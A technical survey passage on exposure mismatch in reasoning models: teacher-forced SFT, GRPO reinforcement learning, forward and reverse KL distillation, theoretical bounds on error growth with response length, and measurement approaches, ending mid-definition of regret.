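# Exposure mismatch in reasoning models: training on external traces, generating from one's own text, and mixed SFT-RL methods

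## Teacher forcing, free-running generation and the training of reasoning models

Exposure mismatch, which most of the literature calls exposure bias, is the difference between the text a language model is given during training and the text it works from in use. It arises when a model learns from text that came from elsewhere and must then continue its own. The idea is about a decade old, but it has come back with reasoning models, which write out a long solution before giving an answer. Developers often train these models on solutions from a stronger model. Since 2025, several research groups have combined such training with practice on the model's own attempts. One possible benefit is a smaller gap between training and use.

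### Writing one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question and any text already written after it (the prefix), the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the prefix, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special end token. The process never erases a token, so a mistake stays in the prefix for the rest of the response. Producing text this way, with the model's own output as its input, is called free-running generation.

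For a reasoning model, the loop can run for a very long time. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training runs that allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and later 65,536. A trace is everything a model writes for one problem, including both the reasoning and the answer.

### Supervised fine-tuning and teacher forcing

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, here called the student, and a collection of traces. When the traces come from another model, that model is the teacher and the traces are external. Write x for the question and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of one external trace. The SFT loss for that trace is

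$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the student's adjustable numbers and p_θ for the probabilities it computes. A token to which the student gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes θ so that the total over all traces falls.

Exposure mismatch concerns the part to the right of the bar. The prefix y₁, …, y_{t−1} comes from the external trace at every position. If the student's most probable token at position t is wrong, the loss goes up, but the prefix for position t+1 still contains the teacher's token. This is called teacher forcing. It resembles an exam in which each answer depends on the previous one, and the examiner gives the candidate the correct answer to each part before the next part begins.

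*Controllable AI* (2026) gives two practical reasons for using teacher forcing. The gradients (the signals the optimiser uses to change θ) are more stable, and all prefixes are available at once, so a computer can process a whole trace in parallel without generating anything.

### Two distributions of prefixes

For a fixed question, the teacher and the student each define a probability for every possible prefix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

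$$d_T(y_{<t}) = \prod_{i<t} p_T(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad d_S(y_{<t}) = \prod_{i<t} p_S(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here p_T belongs to the teacher, p_S to the student, and y_{<t} is short for everything before position t. SFT lowers the student's average loss on prefixes from d_T. In use, the student meets prefixes from d_S. The two distributions agree in full only if the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, which a smaller model will not do. (How fast errors can grow with length when they disagree is a question for theory.)

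A small multiplication shows the difference.

| Line | External trace | Student's own response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 | 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 20 = 320 |
| 3 | 17 × 4 = 68 | ? |
| 4 | 340 + 68 = 408 | ? |

Suppose that after "17 × 20 = 3" the student gives probability 0.80 to the digit 4 and 0.15 to the digit 2. In training, this position adds 0.22 to the loss, and the next prediction starts from "34" regardless of the student's probabilities. In use, the software samples the 2 about 15% of the time, and the student must then continue from a line that no training trace contains. It might write 17 × 4 = 68, add 320 and 68, and answer 388, making no further arithmetic errors. It might also check line 2 and fix it. The SFT loss never measured the student's probabilities on this prefix, so its behaviour there depends on how it generalises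 from similar text.

The slip itself is an ordinary prediction error, because line 1 was a prefix straight from the teacher's trace. Exposure mismatch concerns what happens afterwards. It can also occur without a mistake, because a correct line in a phrasing the teacher never uses also leaves the student with a prefix unlike those in training, though this is probably less harmful.

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, call teacher forcing a "comfort zone" and argue that under ordinary SFT "the model never learns to recover from failure". That is too strong for traces from reasoning models, which can contain wrong steps and their corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* prints a passage in which an early version of the model breaks off with "Wait, wait" and works through an equation again. Filters on training data commonly check only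 the final answer, so traces with wrong steps can pass. But the mistakes in these traces are the teacher's, and a much weaker student may well make others.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described the discrepancy between training and generation in an older type of language model in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They warned that early mistakes could quickly grow and proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces the true tokens with the model's own more and more often as training goes on. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, working with sentences of typically 10 to 30 words.

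Reasoning traces are hundreds of times longer than that, and *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) asserts that models trained on a teacher's traces suffer from "pronounced exposure bias". Such training necessarily creates a mismatch, but how much it harms performance is a separate question, and some students do well despite it. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a project to rebuild DeepSeek's training data in the open, cites a 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1 traces without reinforcement learning. The student scored 55.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), or 43.3% in Hugging Face's own evaluation.

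### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning (RL), the student writes the trace. For mathematics, the reward can be very simple. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the known answer. The reward is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, and the reasoning that leads to the answer receives no separate reward.

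The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" is the RL word for the model as a source of actions, here tokens.) Training on one question starts with a group of responses, called rollouts, that the current model samples. The group size was 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* and 8 for Yan and colleagues. After the checker has assigned a reward r_i to each rollout, the algorithm computes its advantage:

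$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Yan and colleagues leave out the division, so their advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

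The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it for the others. To keep the steps small, GRPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the updated model and under the copy that produced the rollout, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

averaged over tokens. With ε at 0.2, a token from a good rollout brings no further gain once its probability has gone up by a fifth. Many versions also penalise drift away from a fixed reference model. Then the updated model samples new rollouts and the cycle starts again.

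All the prefixes in this procedure come from the model itself or, strictly, from a copy at most a few updates old, so the training distribution is very close to d_S. In the multiplication example, a rollout that contains the incorrect 320 and ends with 388 has reward 0. If other rollouts in the group succeed, the update lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the correct first line. A rollout that contains 320 but corrects the error and ends with 408 has reward 1. If others in the group fail, the update makes the correction more likely. It also makes the error more likely, because every token in a rollout shares one advantage.

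The method is weak on hard questions because when all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, all advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all eight are right. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. External traces can help when all eight are wrong, because they show a working solution that the student could not find.

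The standard way to have both is to run SFT first and RL afterwards. DeepSeek tried RL alone on a very large base model, whose AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it trained the released R1 in stages, with SFT on a few thousand example traces, then RL, another round of SFT and more RL. Mixed SFT-RL methods instead use external traces and the student's own rollouts within a single stage. SFT-then-RL already gives the student plenty of practice on its own prefixes during the RL stage. Beating SFT alone is therefore little evidence that mixing helps, and a mixed method has to beat SFT-then-RL.

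### Distillation and the two directions of KL divergence

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. SFT on external traces is the simplest form, and it uses only the tokens that the teacher wrote. With access to the teacher's full probabilities, one can compare the two models over the whole vocabulary at every position. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) write the loss in a way that separates the choice of which model writes the prefixes from the choice of how to compare the models' next-token probabilities at each prefix. The teacher writes the trace in off-policy distillation, while in on-policy distillation the student writes it and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position.

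For the comparison, most work uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It gives different results depending on which distribution comes first:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The sums run over all possible next tokens v. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives low probability to tokens the teacher would often generate. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student often generates tokens the teacher would almost never generate.

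Suppose the text so far is "17 × 24 =". The teacher gives equal probability to continuing with "17" (17 × 20 + 17 × 4) and "20" (20 × 24 − 3 × 24), and a small probability to "41", which mistakenly adds the two numbers. One student puts almost all its probability on the first method. Another uses both methods but gives far too much probability to "41".

| | "17" | "20" | "41" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
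|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Spread-out student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The spread-out student does much better than the narrow one under forward KL and much worse under reverse KL. This is why forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in the teacher's distribution. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the same contrast with a two-peaked teacher and a student that can form only one peak. Forward KL stretches the student across both peaks, while reverse KL fits it closely to one.

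When the teacher samples the tokens, SFT minimizes forward KL in expectation, because its expected loss at a given prefix equals the forward KL plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. SFT therefore combines teacher-written prefixes with forward KL, while on-policy distillation usually combines student-written prefixes with reverse KL. An experiment that compares these methods changes both the prefix source and the divergence, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to the prefixes alone. Piskorz and colleagues vary the two independently for this reason, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also treats them as separate choices.

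### The shared test bed

Much of the work on mixed SFT-RL methods uses the same student model, traces and benchmarks, which makes the papers easier to compare than is usual in this field. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) lists five such methods that train on the same data.

The student is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters from Alibaba. Its original context window (the longest text it can process) is 4,096 tokens. This is too short for reasoning traces, so the usual setup extends it to 16,384.

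The traces come from DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face had R1 attempt 400,000 problems from a public collection, NuminaMath 1.5, generally twice each, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. It kept the 220,000 problems with at least one correct solution and recommended a subset of 94,000 for SFT. Yan and colleagues started from that subset and removed traces that were longer than 8,192 tokens or had a wrong final answer. The resulting dataset, OpenR1-Math-46k-8192, has about 46,000 problems and their traces. SFT uses the traces, while RL uses the same problems but only their known answers.

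The length filter removes the longest traces, where errors would have the most room to accumulate. Hugging Face found that only 75% of the problems could be solved in under 8,000 tokens, and that most of the rest needed the full 16,000. Limozin and colleagues also cap responses at 8,192 tokens when they test. Results from this setup are therefore weaker evidence about exposure mismatch in longer responses.

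Six benchmarks measure the outcome:

- AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two years of the American invitational exam
- AMC, problems from the American Mathematics Competitions
- MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems
- Minerva, quantitative questions at university level
- OlympiadBench, problems from olympiads

For the small benchmarks, AMC and the two AIME sets, the papers report the average accuracy over 32 responses per problem ("avg@32"). For the others, they use one response per problem ("pass@1"). An AIME year has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Averaging over 32 responses reduces the randomness from sampling, but it doesn't make 30 problems representative of mathematics.

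These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) appeared in September 2024, and R1 in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token, so the student has about a hundredth of the teacher's total. *MOER* (2026), a mixed method from October 2026, still uses the same student, traces and six benchmarks. Experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B can't show whether a stronger student would suffer less from the mismatch, because its prefixes might be closer to its teacher's, or more, because its responses might be much longer.

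## What theory says about errors growing with response length

A mistake near the end of a short answer can affect little later text, but a reasoning model may write another 10,000 tokens after one, so the harm depends on how the model continues. In published results, the total error ranges from growing with the square of the response length to not depending on length. Most of these results are correct, and they differ because they define error differently and rest on different assumptions about the student model.

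### The quadratic bound

The oldest of these results comes from imitation learning, the study of how a machine can learn a task by copying an expert. SFT on external traces fits this description, with the teacher as the expert, a prefix as a situation (a "state"), and the next token as an action. It is a form of behaviour cloning, which is supervised training on an expert's recordings. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error of behaviour cloning can grow quadratically with the length of the task.

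The derivation is short. Let L be the number of steps, and let e_t be the probability that the student acts differently from the expert at step t, in the states that the expert reaches. The average of e_t over all steps is e, and each wrong step costs 1. Assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Until its first mistake, the student is then on exactly the expert's path, so the first mistake falls at step t with probability at most e_t. Training puts no limit on what happens afterwards. In the worst case every remaining step is wrong too, and the expected cost is at most

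$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} e_t\,(L-t+1) \;\le\; L\sum_{t=1}^{L} e_t \;=\; L^2 e$$

If someone put the student back on the expert's path after every mistake, as teacher forcing does, the expected cost would be only Le.

The worst case can really happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence-prediction problem. One can get the same formula from a string of bits in which each bit should copy the one before, and the model flips it by accident with probability e. After one flip, all later bits are wrong until another flip happens to put them right. With e = 0.0001, the numbers are:

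| Length | Wrong bits, starting each time from the correct previous bit | Wrong bits, starting from the model's own previous bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 2,840 |

This is exposure mismatch at its most harmful, and the error rate measured in training gives no warning of it.

But the quadratic bound comes from adding up a penalty over every step, whereas a mathematics benchmark gives one mark for the final answer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) writes the classic bound more generally as R·L·e, where R is the most reward a whole attempt can earn. The student makes at least one mistake with probability at most Le, and loses at most R as a result. R equals L if every step earns a point, which makes the bound quadratic, but R is 1 if only the final answer counts, which reduces the bound to Le. People who quote the quadratic result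 for reasoning models often miss this distinction.

### DAgger and its linear bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The student first trains on the expert's recordings. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert labels every state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The student retrains on the recordings and all the labelled states collected so far, so it learns what to do after its own mistakes. The attempt, labelling and retraining then repeat.

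Suppose the student now disagrees with the expert at rate e′ in the states that the student itself reaches. Ross and colleagues proved that its extra cost is at most

$$u\,L\,e'$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. An expert who can get back on course within a few steps keeps u small, and the bound is linear in L. In a task where one wrong action ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as L, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uL to come within a constant of this bound, with e′ the error rate of the best available student on the states visited during training.

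One shouldn't use the same value in both bounds, though. The student's own states may well be harder than the expert's, so e′ can be larger than e.

The founding theory of training on one's own states gives little support to a gradual shift to self-generated text for its own sake. During data collection, DAgger allows the expert to choose each action with a probability β that shrinks from round to round. This is meant to help in practice, because early students make many mistakes and visit states that won't matter later, but the proof only requires the average of β to approach zero. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, with the expert in control for the first round and the student from then on, often performed best. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, handed over control much more slowly and needed on the order of L² log L rounds for its guarantee.

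DAgger's bound requires an expert who can say what to do in any state. In on-policy distillation, the teacher fills this role because it can supply next-token probabilities after any prefix. RL with an answer checker has no such expert, because the checker only grades the finished response. The bound therefore doesn't apply to RL, even though RL also trains on the student's own prefixes.

### The argument from (1 − e)^L

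A simpler argument is much better known. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, argues that every token carries some probability of leaving the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, the probability of still being inside that set after L tokens is

$$(1-e)^L$$

which falls exponentially. With one fatal error per 10,000 tokens on average, e = 0.0001, it works out as follows:

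| Length L | Probability of no error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 30,000 | 0.05 |

LeCun himself calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the argument: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Miranda argues that the algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether real systems satisfy these assumptions.

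The argument doesn't involve exposure mismatch, because a constant e means that the student does just as well after its own text as after the teacher's. A human copyist with a steady error rate would show the same decay. Exposure mismatch would raise the error rate once the student has left familiar text, so success would fall faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a pattern on repetitive tasks with one correct output, where accuracy stays almost perfect up to a characteristic length and then collapses.

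*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov and Dong, 2025) argues that the probability of success may fall more slowly with length because only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on long-range context, and the others become easier to predict as text accumulates. But concentrating the same expected number of errors in fewer tokens barely changes the probability of success. If a 10,000-token response has one expected error, that probability is about 0.37 whether the risk is spread evenly over all the tokens or confined to 500 of them, each with an error rate of 0.002. The argument works only if the number of hard decisions grows more slowly than the text. That is plausible for a model that spends many tokens checking its work, but less plausible for one writing a long proof in which every line is needed.

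### What recovery changes

The most doubtful of the three assumptions is that errors are never corrected. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* objects that a model reasoning in writing can correct a wrong answer, so the probability of being wrong can go down as well as up. The DeepSeek-R1 passage in which the model stops and reworks an equation is an example.

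A model with two states makes this precise. A response is either on track or off track. At each token, an on-track response slips with probability e, and an off-track response recovers with probability r. If q_t is the probability of being off track after t tokens, then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-r)\,q_t + e\,(1-q_t)$$

The off-track share stops changing when as many responses slip as recover, that is, when e(1 − q) = rq. Solving for q gives

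$$q = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

Starting on track, the share approaches this value as

$$q_t = \frac{e}{e+r}\Big(1-(1-e-r)^t\Big)$$

When r = 0, this reduces to the (1 − e)^L argument. The next table gives the probability of being on track at the end of the response, with e still at 0.0001.

| Recovery rate r | Average time off track | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 | L = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | for ever | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
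| 0.0001 | 10,000 tokens | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 tokens | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 tokens | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Even if a model takes 1,000 tokens on average to correct a mistake, recovery raises the 5% at 30,000 tokens to 91%. After the first few thousand tokens, the result here depends almost entirely on the ratio of r to e and hardly changes with length. Recovery also connects this model to DAgger's u, because an expert who recovers with probability r at each step needs about 1/r steps to get back, so u is about 1/r.

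The model does not account for mistakes that become harder to undo as more text builds on them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe how a false assumption can remain in an agent's memory until the agent acts on it and causes an outside change that no checkpoint can undo. We can include such mistakes by adding a third state, which a response can enter but never leave. Suppose that, with r = 0.001, an off-track response also has a probability of 0.0001 per token of getting permanently stuck. By 30,000 tokens, about 22% of responses would be stuck. The exponential decay returns, but at less than a tenth of its earlier rate.

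The same paper examines 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures can't give a recovery rate r, because the sample excludes runs in which the agents noticed a mistake and went on to succeed.

In the two-state model, the teacher-forced loss from SFT is informative about how often the student slips (e), because slips start from prefixes like the teacher's. It provides little information about how often the student recovers (r) after its own kind of mistake, so two students with the same SFT loss could differ greatly in r. If exposure mismatch does serious harm in long responses, a low r is a likely reason.

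### What the teacher-forced loss already controls

So far, the teacher-forced loss has looked like the wrong measurement, since it never includes the student's own text. Yet it has an exact relation to free-running generation. Let P_T and P_S be the distributions over whole traces when the teacher and the student each write freely. The probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio P_T/P_S is a sum of token-level terms. Averaging over traces from the teacher gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

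$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim d_T}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The left side compares the teacher's complete traces with those the student would write alone, even though every prefix on the right side comes from the teacher. As at a single prefix, the expected SFT loss equals this divergence plus a constant, so lowering the teacher-forced loss brings the student's free-running distribution closer to the teacher's, as measured by this divergence.

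A student with almost no loss on the teacher's prefixes has almost no probability of leaving them, as the multiplication example from the previous section illustrates. After "17 × 20 = 3", the student gave the wrong digit 2 a probability of 0.15. The loss at that position reflects this, because any probability given to 2 is taken from the correct digit, 4. The loss doesn't measure what the student does after writing the 2, but those continuations, however bad, occur in only 15% of the responses that reach this point.

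To turn the divergence into a statement about scores, one needs total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, such as "the final answer is correct". Pinsker's inequality limits it to the square root of half the KL divergence. If the divergence averages d per token, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_T,P_S)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{2}}$$

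With d = 0.00001, the limit is 0.07 at 1,000 tokens and 0.22 at 10,000. If the teacher answers 90% of questions correctly, the student therefore answers at least about 83% correctly at 1,000 tokens and 68% at 10,000. Making the response ten times longer raises the limit about threefold, because the limit grows with the square root of L, much more slowly than the square of L.

The bound gives a strong guarantee only when d is very small. At 10,000 tokens, it gives no information once d reaches 0.0002, because total variation can never exceed 1 anyway. A student can pass that point without being bad at mathematics, since total variation also counts every harmless difference in wording.

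The chain rule also applies to reverse KL, as Di, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*. Reverse KL between whole traces is a sum of reverse KL terms over the student's prefixes, and on-policy distillation minimises this sum. Pinsker's inequality applies to reverse KL as well. Student-written prefixes are therefore not necessary for controlling free-running behaviour, at least if the student can drive either loss close to zero.

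### Guarantees that do not depend on length

Foster and colleagues used the whole-trace view to show that behaviour cloning can avoid any dependence on length. The older analysis estimates an error rate per step and then multiplies by the number of steps. They treat a complete trace as one observation instead, and they train with the logarithmic loss, the same loss as in SFT. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the gap in expected reward between expert and student satisfies

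$$J(\text{expert})-J(\text{student})\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of training traces and |Π| is the number of different students that the training could produce, so log |Π| measures how flexible the student is. (The paper extends the result to infinitely many possible students.) The length L doesn't appear.

The growth of errors with response length can disappear because the number of traces training needs depends on how often whole traces contain a departure from the expert, wherever in the trace it comes. Suppose a candidate student departs from the expert in 1% of traces, at a single token among 10,000. Its error rate per token is only one in a million, but a few hundred traces will very probably include a departure, and one is enough to expose it. The first departure can be looked for in either the expert's or the student's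 traces, because the two write the same text until that point.

A language-model teacher samples its tokens, so its actions vary. For such teachers the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in traces reduces it about tenfold. The gap still doesn't depend on L when R is fixed.

Some of these assumptions fit a reasoning model better than others. The reward range stays fixed when only the final answer counts. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, as the student must to keep log |Π| from growing with length. Training must also find the best student available, which gradient descent only approximates. The hardest requirement is realizability, meaning that one of the possible students must reproduce the expert's probabilities exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game by giving student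 and expert the same architecture, and performance didn't worsen with length. Performance did worsen with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex expert that was harder to learn.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They study a target that deterministically writes one symbol after another and belongs to a learnable class. The number of training examples needed doesn't depend on trace length if the data contain the full traces, but it can grow with length at almost any rate up to linear if the data contain only final answers. Long external traces therefore help in this setting, because they show the learner every step.

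Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, no method that consults the expert on the student's own states can do better in general. This is the strongest theoretical argument against worrying about exposure mismatch. They did find special cases where interaction helps. In one, the expert's first step is so complicated that copying it takes a huge amount of data, but recovering at the second step is easy. A student limited to recordings must learn the hard first step, while one that can ask the expert what to do after its own first step may skip learning it. They admit the construction is artificial, but a small model whose teacher opens with an elaborate plan could be in a similar position.

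### When the student cannot copy its teacher

Realizability doesn't hold when a large model is distilled into a small one. The usual student is about a hundredth of DeepSeek-R1's size. The teacher's next-token probabilities depend on more facts and calculations than the student can store or carry out, so some divergence will remain even with unlimited traces. If that divergence averages d per token, the chain rule gives a total of Ld over a response of L tokens, which grows with length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) call this misspecification in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and give the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example.

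They measure the distance between traces with the squared Hellinger distance, which is close to zero when two distributions nearly agree and behaves much like total variation up to a square. In their construction, some available student is within ε² of the teacher, but next-token training chooses one whose distance is of order

$$\min(1,\ \varepsilon^2 L)$$

In other words, a good student exists, and SFT picks a worse one, by a factor that grows with length.

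Suppose, for example, that training can produce only two students. Student A matches the teacher exactly on 99.9% of questions, but on the other 0.1% it gives each of the teacher's tokens half the probability that the teacher does. Its average divergence is 0.001 × log 2, or about 0.0007 per token. Student B is slightly wrong everywhere, with a divergence of 0.0005 per token. A's rare failures add more to the logarithmic loss than B's small, widespread errors, so SFT selects B at every length. In use, A behaves unlike the teacher on at most one question in a thousand, regardless of length. B's errors accumulate in every response, and by 10,000 tokens they add up to a divergence of 5, enough for its traces to look quite unlike the teacher's.

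Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator that compares the probabilities of entire traces avoids the growth in error with length, but it requires a nested optimisation that is impractical for large models. They also prove that, in some problems, any method that fits one step at a time must incur an extra factor of order L in its error. This result covers some interactive methods, including one that trains each step on states produced by the student's earlier steps, so training on the student's own prefixes does not always avoid the growth. The proof is limited to a student with separate parameters for each step, unlike a transformer, and to a mismatch that is exponentially small in L.

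It is hard to say how much of this applies to a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems. A model can solve AIME questions without copying its teacher exactly. Foster and colleagues show that the length-free guarantee survives a small misfit if some student is close to the teacher over whole traces in χ² divergence, a strict measure that can be infinite where Hellinger distance is small. The misfit may not grow much with length if the student's shortfall is concentrated in a few kinds of problem, but it will if the student makes a little error at every token, as Student B does.

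Misspecification can't explain everything, since on-policy distillation also beats SFT in cases where teacher and student share an architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose noise in the teacher as the reason. In their model, each of the teacher's actions comes from a perfect expert with probability 1 − η and from a source of noise otherwise, and the student's aim is to match the perfect expert. Learning from fixed traces then requires a number of them that grows roughly as

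$$(1-\eta)^{-L}$$

With η = 0.001, this factor is about 2.7 at 1,000 steps and about 22,000 at 10,000. It grows exponentially because the chance that a trace contains no noise is (1 − η)^L, so the familiar exponential argument now applies to the training data. If the student can query the noisy teacher on its own states, the number of rounds it needs grows no faster than L².

This mechanism is convincing when the teacher is very noisy. It fits less well when a checker has already removed traces with wrong answers, and the student aims to match a cleaner version of its teacher, which is more ambitious than imitating it. The experiments are consistent with this. On grade-school math problems, Sriraman and colleagues made the teacher noisy by sampling at temperature 4, which greatly flattens its probabilities, and online methods clearly outperformed SFT. With the ordinary teacher, online methods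 were only competitive with SFT.

### A quadratic theorem for reasoning traces

Quadratic growth has recently reappeared in work on reasoning models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem on it to support a distillation method. The theorem assumes that, on the teacher's prefixes, the total variation distance between the teacher's and student's next steps is at most ε on average, and concludes that the distance between whole traces grows as L² in the worst case.

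Their proof splits the whole-trace distance into one term per step, each averaged over the student's prefixes. The assumption covers only the teacher's prefixes, so they argue that these terms can become much larger than ε once the student's prefixes differ from the teacher's, and they arrive at L²ε.

The same distance can be split over the teacher's prefixes. Imagine a series of mixed traces in which the teacher writes the first k steps and the student writes the rest. At k = 0 the student writes everything, and at k = L the teacher does. Two neighbouring mixtures, k − 1 and k, differ only in who writes step k. Both reach that step through a teacher-written prefix, and in both the student continues afterwards in the same way. Their distance is therefore at most ε. Adding up the L changes gives

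$$\mathrm{TV}(P_T,P_S)\;\le\;L\,\varepsilon$$

The quadratic expression is still a valid upper bound, since L²ε is larger than Lε, but it is needlessly loose, and the quadratic growth it describes can't occur. In a later theorem in the same appendix, Wang and colleagues wrongly reuse it as a lower bound, stating that the distance is at least of order L²ε. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, L²ε is 100, while total variation never exceeds 1 and is at most 0.1 here.

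The extra factor of L comes from adding up divergences that can grow with each step. After l − 1 steps, the student's and teacher's distributions over prefixes differ by at most (l − 1)ε in total variation. The average divergence at step l, measured on the student's own prefixes, can therefore rise from ε to as much as lε. Adding these values over all L steps gives about L²ε/2. Each value is a valid measure of how far the student has strayed by that step, but their sum is a total of per-step costs, like the one Ross and Bagnell counted, rather than the probability of a different final answer.

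Wang and colleagues also measured a divergence that grows along the response, and that finding doesn't depend on the theorem. A steady rise at each step is compatible with the linear bound. But the linear bound isn't reassuring either. With ε = 0.0001, it reaches 1 at 10,000 steps, and beyond that length it does not rule out the student failing every question its teacher gets right.

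## Measurements of error growth when models read their own output

A student makes some errors even when every prefix comes from its teacher, so a long response full of mistakes does not prove exposure mismatch. To isolate the mismatch, researchers must compare the student's errors on its own prefixes with its errors on teacher prefixes of the same length. Some use token probabilities to measure how much the student and teacher disagree after each kind of prefix. Others edit what a model has already written and check whether its next answers get worse.

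### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, turned the comparison into a single number. At each position, take the forward KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities. Its average over the first l positions, on teacher-written prefixes, is the ordinary modelling error:

$$\varepsilon(l)=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim d_T}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T\,\|\,p_S\big)\Big]$$

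Its total over the same positions, on student-written prefixes, is the regret:

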